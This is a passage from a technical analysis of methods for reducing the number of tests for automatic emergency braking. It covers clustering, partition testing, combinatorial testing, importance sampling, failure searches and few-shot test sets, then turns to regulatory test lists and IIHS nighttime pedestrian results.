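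The experiment is the most direct evidence because the researchers ran a braking system on the collection as well as on the representatives. However, it covers only one country's crashes and one idealised system, with perfect sensors, no processing delay and exact knowledge of the road's grip. A real system has more sources of variation, so its clusters would probably be even more mixed. The collection also contained only crashes, so the experiment could not test whether the system brakes needlessly.

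Sander and Lubbe leave open the possibility that clustering can work. According to the thesis, they had no time to try neural networks, and a non-linear way of compressing the variables might separate the groups better. They advise simulating widely and using a limited number of physical tests to check the simulations.

In their study of British junction crashes, Nitsche and colleagues accepted an average silhouette width of 0.38, which Sander considers weak. They also clustered all kinds of junction crash together, so their groups may mainly separate one kind of crash from another. Such groups can describe the accident record well but fail to predict what a braking system does.

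### Ten tests, chosen in different ways

Clustering could still be worthwhile if imperfect clusters find more failures than picking situations at random. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review two decades of research on this comparison for software. If a share θ of all situations makes the system fail, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

P = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

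If cluster i has a failing share θᵢ and the engineer picks nᵢ of its members at random, the probability is

P = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

Suppose a collection has 1,000 situations, the system fails in 50 of them (5%), and there is time for ten tests. The last column of the table shows the failure share the engineer would estimate by weighting each result by the size of its cluster.

| How the ten tests are chosen | Where the 50 failures are | Chance of finding a failure | Estimated failure share |
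|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | Anywhere | 40% | 0%, 10%, 20% and so on |
| One from each of ten clusters of 100 | Five in each cluster | 40% | 0%, 10%, 20% and so on |
| One from each of ten clusters of 100 | Half of one cluster | 50% | 0% or 10% |
| One from each of ten clusters, one of which has 50 members | Exactly that cluster | 100% | 5% |
| One from a cluster of 910 and one from each of nine clusters of 10 | All in the large cluster | 5.5% | 0% or 91% |

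One test per cluster finds the failure more often than random choice if the clusters are good, and always finds it if they are perfect. But it can also do seven times worse than random choice. In the last row, nine of the ten tests go to 9% of the situations, none of which fails, leaving a single test for the remaining 910.

The formula for clusters assumes that the engineer picks a random member, but the medoid is always the same member. If half of the scenarios in a cluster lead to failure, the medoid is either one of them or not, so repeating the test adds no information. Failures also tend to occur at the highest speeds and smallest gaps, which are often far from the centre of a cluster. A random member is probably the better choice for finding failures.

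Hamlet and Taylor simulated many such comparisons, varying the number of groups, how homogeneous they were and where the failures lay. In one series, random choice was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. In a typical case with 25 groups, 32 random tests matched 25 tests chosen by group. Partition testing had a clear advantage only when a few groups had a failure rate far above the average. Making the groups more homogeneous mattered much less. The simulations modeled software failures, not traffic, but the formulas aren't specific to software.

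This suggests grouping situations around suspected weaknesses. Hamlet and Taylor propose more tests for program parts that are likely to contain faults, such as those that have failed before or were changed late. For AEB, one such group would be fast two-wheelers that approach from the side, because the 60° sensor in Cao and colleagues' simulations did not detect them in time. An engineer who knows how the sensors work can define this group before clustering any data.

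Tests chosen to provoke failures do not show how often the system fails in ordinary use, so Hamlet and Taylor treat finding failures and estimating their frequency as separate purposes. They calculate that a hundred successful tests, one in each of a hundred groups, give high confidence only that the system fails less than about once in 25 cases. Showing a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence would take 4.6 million successful tests drawn from everyday use.

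This problem is most serious for needless braking. Suppose the system brakes for no reason in one of every 10,000 situations in a harmless cluster. The cluster is almost perfectly homogeneous, so one test will almost certainly pass. Yet if a car meets one of these situations per kilometre, it will brake needlessly 100 times per million kilometres, a hundred times the illustrative limit used earlier for road tests. One test per cluster can reveal a system that usually fails in that kind of situation, but is unlikely to reveal one that fails rarely.

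### Rare situations

Running one test per cluster is better than choosing tests at random when a rare kind of situation has its own cluster. If ten of 1,000 situations form such a cluster, ten random tests miss it about 90% of the time, while one test per cluster always includes it. Hamlet and Taylor see no other way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up by chance.

Clustering algorithms do not always give rare situations their own cluster. With Gower's coefficient no distance exceeds 1, so giving one odd situation its own cluster lowers the total distance that k-medoids minimises by at most 1. Suppose the algorithm could instead split a common group of 500 situations and reduce their average distance to the medoid from 0.10 to 0.08. That lowers the total by 10, so the algorithm splits the common group. It would need more than ten odd situations of the same kind to give them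 a cluster instead. This is why k-medoids put rare events into large clusters in Watanabe and colleagues' comparison.

*Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing* (2024) groups simulated collisions into eight clusters by speed, angle of impact and the tested car's response time. It sets a minimum cluster size to avoid unrepresentative clusters. This keeps the list of tests short, but a very unusual collision then has to share a cluster with more ordinary ones.

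Density-based clustering leaves isolated situations outside every cluster. In Mütsch and colleagues' study, these made up more than half of the collection. If testers treated them as one more group and tested a random sample, the sample would have to be large because the situations have so little in common.

Weighting by frequency can remove rare situations that the clustering preserved. In *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*, Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024) criticise Euro NCAP for selecting mainly the most frequent crash scenarios, which leaves out rarer and more severe ones. They chose their scenarios from the accident records of the insurer Swiss Re, using a score that reflects both frequency and severity. If such a score were the product of the two, a crash type with 2% of the crashes and ten times the average damage would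 count as much as one with 20% of the crashes and average damage.

### When the software changes

One test may represent a cluster for one software version but not for the next. For example, a cluster might contain harmless situations in which the car ahead slows down and then turns off, with a smallest time-to-collision (TTC) between 1.2 and 2 s and a medoid at 1.6 s. A system that brakes at a TTC of 1 s never intervenes, so the cluster is homogeneous and the medoid represents it. An update then raises the threshold to 1.5 s to prevent more crashes. The system now brakes needlessly in every situation below 1.5 s, which is three in eight if the values are evenly spread. The medoid still passes, and the clusters stay the same because they describe only the traffic.

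Fixing faults also reduces the value of the tests that found them. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once programmers have corrected all faults of a certain kind, there is no reason to believe the tests that exposed them have any further significance. They consider a final test assembled from such tests particularly untrustworthy. If a team adjusts its braking software until it passes the medoid tests, the passes show that the adjustments worked for the medoids, but not that the software improved on the other scenarios in the clusters. The risk is greater when engineers retrain a neural network on the test scenarios themselves.

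For each version, a team can simulate the whole collection again and check whether every cluster is still homogeneous. In real time, 1,000 situations of 10 seconds take less than three hours. A million take 116 days, but software-in-the-loop (SiL) simulators can share the work. The team then uses the short list mainly to choose what to run on the track.

### More than one test per cluster

The simplest remedy is to test several members of each cluster, with more tests for larger clusters. According to Chen and colleagues, Weyuker and Jeng showed in 1991 that grouped tests find failures at least as reliably as random ones if all groups have the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this to groups of different sizes, showing that if each group gets tests in proportion to its size, the grouped tests are never worse than the same number of random ones, wherever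 the failures are. They proved that no other allocation has this guarantee. An engineer who concentrates tests where failures seem likely can do better, but may do worse if the guess is wrong.

With few tests, it is often impossible to sample clusters in exact proportion to their size. In the example with one cluster of 910 and nine of 10, ten tests would have to include 9.1 from the large cluster and a tenth of a test from each small one. Chen and colleagues describe a procedure that comes as close as possible: every cluster first gets one test, and each further test goes to the cluster with the smallest share of its members tested so far. Here, the next 90 tests would all go to the large cluster. After eight of them, or 18 tests in total, the chance of finding a failure reaches the 40% that ten random tests achieve. Including every small cluster therefore takes eight more tests than random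 testing to reach the same chance.

If there is no reason to prefer a particular grouping, Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the range of inputs into as many equal parts as there are tests and picking one input at random from each. In experiments on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, this improved on random choice by about 7.5% on average and by up to 27%. The benefit is modest, but dividing the range takes very little effort.

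Testing several members of a cluster can also show whether it is mixed. If 29 randomly chosen members all pass, the zero-event rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the cluster would fail. For ten clusters, this takes 290 tests. Simulating all 1,000 situations would take less than four times as long and give a result for every one, which supports Sander and Lubbe's advice to simulate widely.

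### Testing the edges

Engineers can look for the point at which the system starts to fail instead of spreading tests over a cluster. Di Lillo and colleagues did this on a track with thirteen cars. In each scenario, they started at the lowest speed in their protocol and raised it by 10 km/h at a time until the car no longer braked at all or they reached the highest speed. For a car approaching another travelling at 20 km/h, the protocol covered speeds from 55 to 125 km/h. This method gives each car's limit to within 10 km/h, which is far more informative than a pass or fail at one typical speed.

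This method assumes that a car that does not react at one speed will not react at any higher speed. The team also assumed that a car that fails a test by day would fail it at night, so they skipped those night tests. These assumptions are usually reasonable. A similar assumption would not work for the pedestrian's walking speed in the earlier example, because the car hits the pedestrian only within a narrow band of walking speeds.

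The team also counted any braking as a success, even if the car still hit the target, so their limits are the speeds at which the system stops responding. These can be far from the speeds at which it stops preventing crashes.

### Grouping by how the danger develops

Another answer is to group situations by what happens when the system encounters them. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, simulated an automated car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses behind a truck and another car that block the view. They varied the automated car's starting position, the pedestrian's waiting time and the other car's speed. To find dangerous combinations, a search algorithm chose each new one based on earlier results, stopping after about 400 runs.

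The researchers used dynamic time warping to compare the runs in two ways, by the path of the tested car and by the course of criticality, meaning how a measure of danger rose and fell during the run. They measured danger by the distance between car and pedestrian along their paths, and by the worst-time-to-collision, which is the time until the two could collide if both moved in the worst possible way. They then compressed the results with a non-linear method of the kind Sander's thesis suggests, and applied density-based clustering.

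Grouping the runs by the distance measure produced a dangerous and a harmless cluster, while grouping them by worst-time-to-collision produced clusters of high, medium and low danger. When the researchers grouped the runs by the car's path, the borders between the clusters met where the danger was greatest. This is a good reason to test the edges of clusters, because a small change there decides whether the car passes before the pedestrian, after the pedestrian or not at all.

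For the short list, they selected the 15 most extreme scenarios from the edge of each of two clusters and one from each centre, which makes 32 scenarios instead of about 400. Fremont and colleagues ran about 25 track tests in half a day. At that pace, the short list would take a little more than half a day and the full set eight days.

Schütt and colleagues also simulated a T-junction in a different simulator, with about 300 runs. The crashes formed their own cluster, but partly because this simulator stopped each run at impact, which cut the recorded paths short. Their way of finding extreme scenarios does not work for irregularly shaped clusters like this one, and they produced no short list. The method may therefore need a failure region with a simple outline, which real systems do not always have.

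Grouping scenarios by how their criticality changes over time comes closer to meeting the condition for using a single test per cluster than grouping them by initial speeds and distances, because the clusters reflect how the system behaved. But it requires simulating the scenarios first, so it can reduce only the number of later tests on a bench or a track. The process must also be repeated for every software version. Comparing every pair among about 300 scenarios took around three hours. The researchers estimate that the 3,375 scenarios of a full grid would take 15 days, or about a year with some of the measures.

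They did not check whether the 32 scenarios lead to the same verdict on a system as all 400, and they do not say how many critical scenarios the list might miss. They also suggest dropping scenarios with little interaction between the car and the pedestrian. This may be acceptable for assessing an automated car's crash record, but a test for needless braking depends on those scenarios.

Clustering after simulation is easier to justify when the groups have a narrower purpose. In *A method for predicting crash configurations using counterfactual simulations and real-world data*, Leledakis, Lindman and colleagues (2021) wanted to know which crashes will remain once cars have AEB, so that engineers can design seat belts and airbags for them. They simulated a conceptual AEB system in 1,010 rear-end crashes on Swedish highways and 4,814 crossing crashes at urban junctions, many of them variations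 of recorded ones. They then took the crashes the system had not avoided and clustered them by the angles and speeds at impact, which gave five representative crashes for highways and 52 for junctions.

The researchers rejected the silhouette width for choosing the number of clusters, partly because it ignores absolute size. Its value stays the same if all distances are ten times larger, so a cluster whose impact speeds differ by up to 3 km/h can score the same as one whose speeds differ by up to 30 km/h. Instead, they set the largest difference they would accept within a cluster and the smallest between two clusters, then chose the number of clusters that best fitted these limits. An engineer testing AEB could do the same with speeds and gaps. The limits would need to be tightest near the speed at which the system starts to fail, and finding that speed also requires simulations.

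Grouping only the failures can also be useful. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated cars in simulation, removes near-duplicates from the failures it finds, then groups the rest by how each run developed. Two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions, for example, count as one kind of failure. Engineers can see how many different faults they may have to fix and start with one example of each. Because the grouping leaves out runs that ended safely, it doesn't help them decide which passes to trust.

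## What other methods cut the number of tests?

Clustering reduces a team's existing collection of situations. Other methods leave out combinations of parameter values, test parts of the system separately, or steer test runs towards likely failures. These methods save work on different tasks, so their savings are not directly comparable.

### Every pair instead of every combination

Combinatorial testing assumes that most faults appear when only a few conditions coincide. The engineer therefore writes a list in which every pair of values, or every triple, occurs in at least one test. With two kinds of road, two kinds of light and two kinds of road user there are eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

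| Test | Road | Light | Crossing road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Pedestrian |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Cyclist |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Cyclist |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Pedestrian |

A system that misses cyclists at night fails test 2, but one that misses them only at night on a wet road passes all four tests.

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. For fifteen parameters with five values each, the full grid has 30.5 billion tests. Covering every pair of values takes at least 25, because any two parameters have 25 combinations of values and each test covers only one of them. The actual minimum is somewhat higher, since 25 tests can cover all pairs for at most six such parameters. Covering every combination of values for any three parameters takes at least 125 tests, or about 21 minutes on a hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) bench.

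*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies of existing software in other fields, where combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. Amersbach and Winner found no such data for automated driving and assumed that testing would require combinations of three to ten values.

Tests of object recognition give some reason to expect that features of a scene have combined effects. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), a program detected a pedestrian in white trousers but missed the white car in the same scene. With a different type of white car, the program detected the car and missed the pedestrian.

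A list of 125 tests contains at most 125 of the 625 possible combinations of four parameters, so if a failure needs one particular combination, the list has at most a 20% chance of including it. Like a grid, the list can also miss failures that occur only between the values the engineer picked. The 2018 work therefore uses a covering list for parameters with separate values, such as the type of car, and a search for continuous ones.

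*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng et al., 2021) applies combinatorial testing to Apollo 6, an open-source driving system. The tool first combines general conditions, leaving out impossible combinations, and then picks a map and exact values at random. In the tests, Apollo sometimes could not make a simple right turn, accelerated uncomfortably or drove dangerously. The share of failed tests is a poor guide to how often the system would fail in real traffic, because combinatorial tests include rare values about as often as common ones.

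### Testing the parts separately

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has to detect an object, work out what it is, predict its movement, decide whether to brake, and brake. In functional decomposition, engineers test these steps separately, each with its own pass criterion. The position of the sun affects the camera but not the brakes, so engineers don't have to test every combination of sun position and brake temperature.

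If nine of the 15 parameters affect sensing, six affect the decision and four affect braking, with some overlap, the three separate grids contain 5⁹ + 5⁶ + 5⁴ combinations, or about 2 million. The full grid contains about 15,000 times as many.

Amersbach and Winner estimated a much smaller saving, a factor of 20 to 130, because they started from lists that combinatorial testing had already shortened. They calculated that, for nine motorway scenarios, the number of tests needed to cover every triple of values would fall from 6.8 million to 50,000. The number needed to cover every combination of ten values would fall from 670 trillion to 31 trillion, which is still far too many to run.

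Part of the saving comes from having fewer parameters in each step, and part from sharing one set of sensing tests among similar scenarios. Another part depends on Amersbach and Winner's assumption that a single step is simpler than the whole system, so fewer conditions have to coincide to cause a fault. Lowering the number of conditions by one makes the list of tests about ten times shorter. They had no failure data to support the assumption, and they chose the parameters and step widths themselves.

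Separate tests can miss errors that are harmless alone but dangerous together. In the earlier example of a stop from 80 km/h, the car had 1 m to spare. Suppose that sensing passes its test with a distance error of up to 0.6 m, and the software passes with a delay of up to 0.03 s, in which the car travels 0.67 m. With either error alone, the car still stops before the obstacle. Together they can use up 1.27 m, and the car then hits the obstacle at about 8 km/h. Engineers can prevent this by allowing each step at most half of the spare metre, but then a sensor with an error of 0.6 m fails even if the rest of the system is fast enough to compensate.

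Amersbach and Winner say that somebody still has to prove that separate tests can replace tests of the complete system. The method also requires the system to have separable steps, and an end-to-end neural network does not have them.

### Running dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling is meant for estimating a failure rate. Engineers run dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic, then give each result a weight that corrects for this:

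estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ fᵢ × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if the system fails in run i and 0 otherwise. The probability of scenario xᵢ is p(xᵢ) in traffic and q(xᵢ) in the test.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is very tight, and AEB fails in 10% of the tight ones and in none of the others. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000. Estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 failures, as in the calculation for fatal crashes, so a team that samples cut-ins as they occur in traffic needs about 960,000 runs.

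If the team makes half of the test runs tight, each tight run gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 50 of the 500 tight ones fail, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, which is again one in 10,000. The team now needs about 1,800 runs for the same precision, about 500 times fewer. The rarer the dangerous situations are in traffic, the more this method reduces the number of runs.

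However, the engineer has to know where the failures lie. Suppose AEB also fails in one ordinary cut-in in 20,000, for a reason nobody suspected. The true rate is then 1.5 in 10,000. The 500 ordinary runs have a 97.5% chance of showing no such failure, in which case the estimate stays at about one in 10,000, a third too low. If one of them does fail, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 14 times the true rate. The weighted estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a team usually runs the tests only once. False activations can arise in ordinary traffic, so a distribution that favours near-collisions would make the estimate of their rate worse.

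*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) describes an early procedure that models lane changes from recorded driving, alters the model to make risky lane changes more frequent, searches for the alteration that works best, and converts the results back into real-world terms. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains how to cover several dangerous regions at once by mixing distributions centred on the most likely dangerous scenarios.

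Making the tests as dangerous as possible does not reduce the number needed. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) simulates a car following another at 70 km/h with a gap of 15 m, over 100 time steps. One comparison method makes the car miss the vehicle ahead half the time, whatever the situation. This should produce frequent crashes, but ones that would be very unlikely in real driving. If the real sensor misses the vehicle in 1% of the steps, a run with 50 misses has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ and adds almost nothing to the estimated crash probability.

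Engineers can also estimate the rate of a rare event in stages. According to *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021), researchers used such a method to estimate the collision rate of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, on a motorway. At each stage they kept the most dangerous runs and varied them slightly to create the next set. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the collision rate. If each of four stages keeps the most dangerous tenth, and the runs kept at the last stage are those that end in a collision, the rate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, this estimate takes 4,000 runs, whereas 4,000 random runs would have a two-in-three chance of showing no collision.

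Simulation can also make a failure rate estimated from real tests more precise. *Sim2Val* (2025) combines a few scenarios run both in reality and in simulation with many that are only simulated. Suppose a car fails 10 of 100 track tests, and the simulator predicts failure in 12% of those scenarios but in only 8% of all scenarios. The track tests were then harder than average, so the estimate drops below 10%. With many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of track tests needed to about a fifth. The method does not reduce the number of track tests if the simulator never shows a failure, as happened with the modular software in the model-car experiment.

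### Searching for failures

Search methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps the scenarios that came closest to a collision, mixes and slightly changes their parameter values, and runs the new versions.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested commercial software for driverless trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In their simulations, a car cuts in, and the simulator adds errors to the position that the truck perceives. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random errors. The researchers then gave two programs 1,000 training runs each to learn which errors cause collisions. One, adaptive stress testing, earns a higher score for collisions that need only likely errors. The other repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples.

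| Choice of errors | Runs after training | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% of runs |
| Generative model | 300 | 9 |

Adaptive stress testing was far more efficient, but tended to repeat a single pattern. The generative model found fewer collisions, but the errors involved were more likely and more varied. In four of the model's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked in time, so only the other five revealed a fault in the software.

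Despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues did not convert these collisions into a failure rate. They also assumed an upper limit on sensor errors instead of measuring the errors of a real sensor.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, save time by choosing a simulator for each run. One of their tests is an emergency-braking scenario with a crossing pedestrian, and a run fails if the moving car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian. They first ran a set of scenarios in a simple simulator and in a detailed one, and trained a program to predict when the two would agree. The search then uses the simple simulator only where the program expects agreement. They compared this with three other searches, each lasting three hours, and averaged six repetitions:

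| Search | Runs | Failures confirmed in the detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 |
| Detailed simulator, with a model that predicts clear results | 310 | 164 |
| Both simulators, chosen run by run | 410 | 247 |

The combined search also needed 33% fewer runs in the detailed simulator than the search that used only that simulator. However, when Sorokin and colleagues repeated a sample of the runs that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one. This may be acceptable when searching for faults, but passes in the simple simulator are poor evidence that the system is safe. Collecting the paired training runs took 7.4 hours, so the method saves time overall only across several searches.

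The same braking software failed in 60% of the runs in the combined search and in 21% of those with the detailed simulator alone. The share depends on the search, so it can't be used to estimate how often the software fails, a task Hamlet and Taylor distinguish from finding failures.

The number of failures a search finds can also be misleading, because many may be versions of the same fault. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) warns that a search that only follows up known failures may produce duplicates, while one that only explores uncertain regions may use its runs on harmless scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues used density-based clustering to group the failures from all their searches. The combined search found failures in 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone, but its failures were less evenly spread among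 the groups.

*Dynasto* searches for failures in two steps. A learning program first drives another car to provoke a collision, and a genetic algorithm then replays the successful manoeuvres while varying the starting positions and speeds. With the same budget of 4,000, this found 60 to 70% more valid failures than the learning program alone. The roughly 200 distinct failures per system fell into about 12 types.

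A failure counts as valid only if the other car kept a safe distance when it started its manoeuvre. The rule is needed because a search can always produce collisions that no system could prevent, but it is lenient towards the other car. If both cars are travelling at 90 km/h, the formula requires a gap of 10 m, or 0.4 s of driving time, which most drivers would call dangerously close. Some failures that count as valid may therefore be weak evidence about a system that has to work alongside human drivers. The simulator is also simple and two-dimensional.

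None of these searches is designed to find needless braking. A team could search for hard braking in harmless situations, but it would have to rerun each scenario with AEB switched off to check that no collision occurs.

### A small set chosen in advance

Authorities and independent testers often have time for only a few dozen tests. In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that importance sampling is unreliable with so few tests, because chance decides which scenarios are drawn. They calculate a fixed set instead. As in clustering, each test is weighted by the share of traffic that lies closer to it than to any other test. But k-medoids chooses the tests that minimize the total distance from each scenario to its nearest test, while this method chooses those whose weighted result best matches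 the known crash rates of several simulated drivers.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, replaced the plain distance with a similarity measure that a neural network learns from those driver models. They described cut-ins by two parameters, the gap and the closing speed. They used four driver models, from cautious to aggressive, to choose the tests, and three others in place of the cars under test. The table gives the average error of the estimated crash rate, as a percentage of the true rate. The second figure in each cell is the error for tests spread evenly over the parameter space.

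| True crash rate per cut-in | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 24% / 113% | 20% / 97% | 13% / 59% |
| 0.14% | 42% / 124% | 27% / 100% | 14% / 62% |
| 0.07% | 35% / 162% | 31% / 116% | 23% / 76% |

For the first model, it would take roughly 5,000 runs with random cut-ins from traffic to reach an average error of 20%, which the chosen set reached with ten. Most of the chosen tests lie near the boundary between crashing and not crashing, where the four driver models disagree. A few tests with large weights represent the harmless cut-ins, which are the majority.

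The method needs fewer tests because it uses existing knowledge about the cars. All seven driver models use the same formula for following another car, with different settings. The error limit is guaranteed only if the tested car behaves like a mixture of the four known ones, and none of those behaves like a car whose camera overlooks a dark car in the rain. Two parameters are also very few. As with medoid tests, makers can adjust their software to a fixed set of tests.

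Core-set selection also picks a small set in advance, but without estimating a crash rate. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) describes one version, which covers all points with a fixed number of balls that are as small as possible. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple approximation of this to build a set of driving scenarios, repeatedly adding the scenario farthest from those already chosen.

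From the six cut-ins in the clustering example, this rule first picks B, one of the two most central, and then F, the tight cut-in on a wet road. K-medoids, also limited to two tests, picked B and D instead. Core-set selection is therefore better at including unusual situations, but it would also pick a recording error, which is far from everything else too.

### Choosing by purpose

| Method | Finding faults | Estimating a failure rate | Re-testing after an update |
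|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial testing | Good if few conditions have to coincide | Unsuitable | Good, with the same list each time |
| Functional decomposition | Good within one step | Needs a model of how errors combine | Good if the update changes only one step |
| Importance sampling | Possible | Best, if the dangerous regions are known | The old distribution may miss new weaknesses |
| Failure search | Best | Unsuitable | Known failures are quick to repeat, new ones need a new search |
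| Few-shot set | Weak | Rough, but with very few tests | Good if the new version still resembles the assumed cars |
| Clustering | Good for rare situations with their own cluster | Only if clusters are homogeneous | Good, if the team checks the clusters again |

After an update, a team wants to know quickly whether anything has become worse. A fixed list of tests lets the team compare the two versions directly. A learned adversary, such as Warner and colleagues' adaptive stress testing, is less convenient for this. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) criticises such methods because the adversary must be retrained whenever the driving software changes.

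Repeating only the hardest tests is not a reliable way to cut their number either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examined eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a critical test and still fail a less critical one. For AEB, physics makes this less likely when the tests differ only in speed, but an update to object recognition can also change the results of easy tests.

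Clustering mainly organises situations, so it combines well with the other methods. Most combinations so far use it after a search, to sort failures. *Dynasto* does this, and so do Warner and colleagues, who grouped 300 failures from adaptive stress testing into three patterns. For each pattern, they rebuilt a typical series of sensor errors and ran it through the software. These errors caused collisions again, both in the same scenario and in similar ones. This is a stronger check than inspecting the groups by eye.

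Clustering can also come earlier. Li, He and colleagues used k-means to divide the parameter space by how the four driver models performed, and drew the training sets for their neural network from every part. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses combinatorial testing, then random sampling, and then takes the centres of k-means clusters as the tests. The last step brings back the problem of mixed clusters. Clusters of failures might be more useful as a starting point for importance sampling, with one test distribution for each cluster, because importance sampling requires knowledge of where the dangerous regions are.

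## How do approval rules and safety ratings deal with untested situations?

Authorities and rating bodies can run only a few dozen tests per car and must treat every maker alike. US law requires safety standards to be objective, so that two laboratories testing the same car get the same result. Rules for emergency braking therefore consist mainly of short lists of track tests.

### What the lists contain

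The US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), as eCFR prints it, has 24 variants:

| What the car meets | Speed of the tested car | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | 2 |
| Car travelling at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | 2 |
| Car that brakes ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 4 |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 10 to 60 km/h, or 10 to 50 km/h if parked cars hide the pedestrian | 6 |
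| Pedestrian standing in the road | 10 to 55 km/h | 3 |
| Pedestrian walking along the road | 10 to 65 km/h | 3 |
| Steel plate, or a gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | 4 |

The variants of one situation differ in lighting, whether the driver brakes, and where the pedestrian comes from. Twenty variants test for missed braking and four test for needless braking.

Where the table gives a range, the testers may choose any speed within it. US makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA tests some of them afterwards. Suppose a system fails to stop for a stationary car only between 60 and 65 km/h. One test at a random speed from 10 to 80 km/h has a 7% chance of finding the fault, and ten such tests have a 52% chance. But the maker doesn't know which speeds the agency will choose, and a failure at any of them can lead to a recall, so it has good reason to test the whole range itself.

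The standard fixes most other test conditions. The pedestrian dummy moves at 5 km/h, or at 8 km/h when it crosses from the left, and its start is timed to put it in front of the car. The track must be dry and even, with no rain or fog, and the sensors must be clean. The car may not pass under a bridge, and nothing may stand within 7.4 m of its path unless the test requires it. These conditions exclude many of the objects whose radar echoes can cause needless braking. Both harmless situations take place in daylight.

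For dirty sensors, the standard requires the car to detect that its performance has dropped and warn the driver, instead of requiring a test. It includes no collision tests above 100 km/h, although the system has to work up to 145 km/h.

Many other countries apply *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers emergency braking in cars and light vans. It comes from UNECE, the UN economic commission that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules. The regulation's list of test situations has changed since it took effect in January 2020. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan had objected that the situations for judging false reactions came from a rule for heavy vehicles on highways, and that nobody had checked whether they suited cars in cities. A later amendment revised that part. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 02 series of amendments* (2020) added a test with a bicycle, which the UN forum adopted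 in March 2021. Before then, a car could meet the regulation without a bicycle test.

A separate rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers systems that control both steering and speed while the driver supervises. These systems encounter far more kinds of situation than AEB does, and the regulation requires more than track tests. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the proposal lists physical tests, monitoring of cars in use and requirements for how the manufacturer manages safety. China has its own mandatory standard for such systems, due to apply from January 2027.

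In the United States, the only common minimum for AEB so far is a voluntary pledge that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, arranged with NHTSA in 2016. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 makers have now met it. The car had to slow by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. This was a low requirement, since a car could meet it by slowing from 12 to 2 mph in one test and not braking at all in the other. Many current models do much better, and in 2024 IIHS replaced its own test with a higher-speed one that includes a motorcycle and a lorry trailer.

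### A change of clothes

IIHS also tested a pedestrian dummy in clothing other than the black shirt and blue trousers of its standard test. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, dressed an adult dummy in four outfits and moved it across a dark track in front of three 2023-model vehicles driving at 40 km/h. The crossing had 0, 10 or 20 lux of light from towers; the federal recommendation for crossings is 20 lux.

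The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average share of their speed that these two cars lost before reaching the dummy, with low beams:

| Car and light | Black clothes | Black with reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White clothes |
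|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, unlit | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
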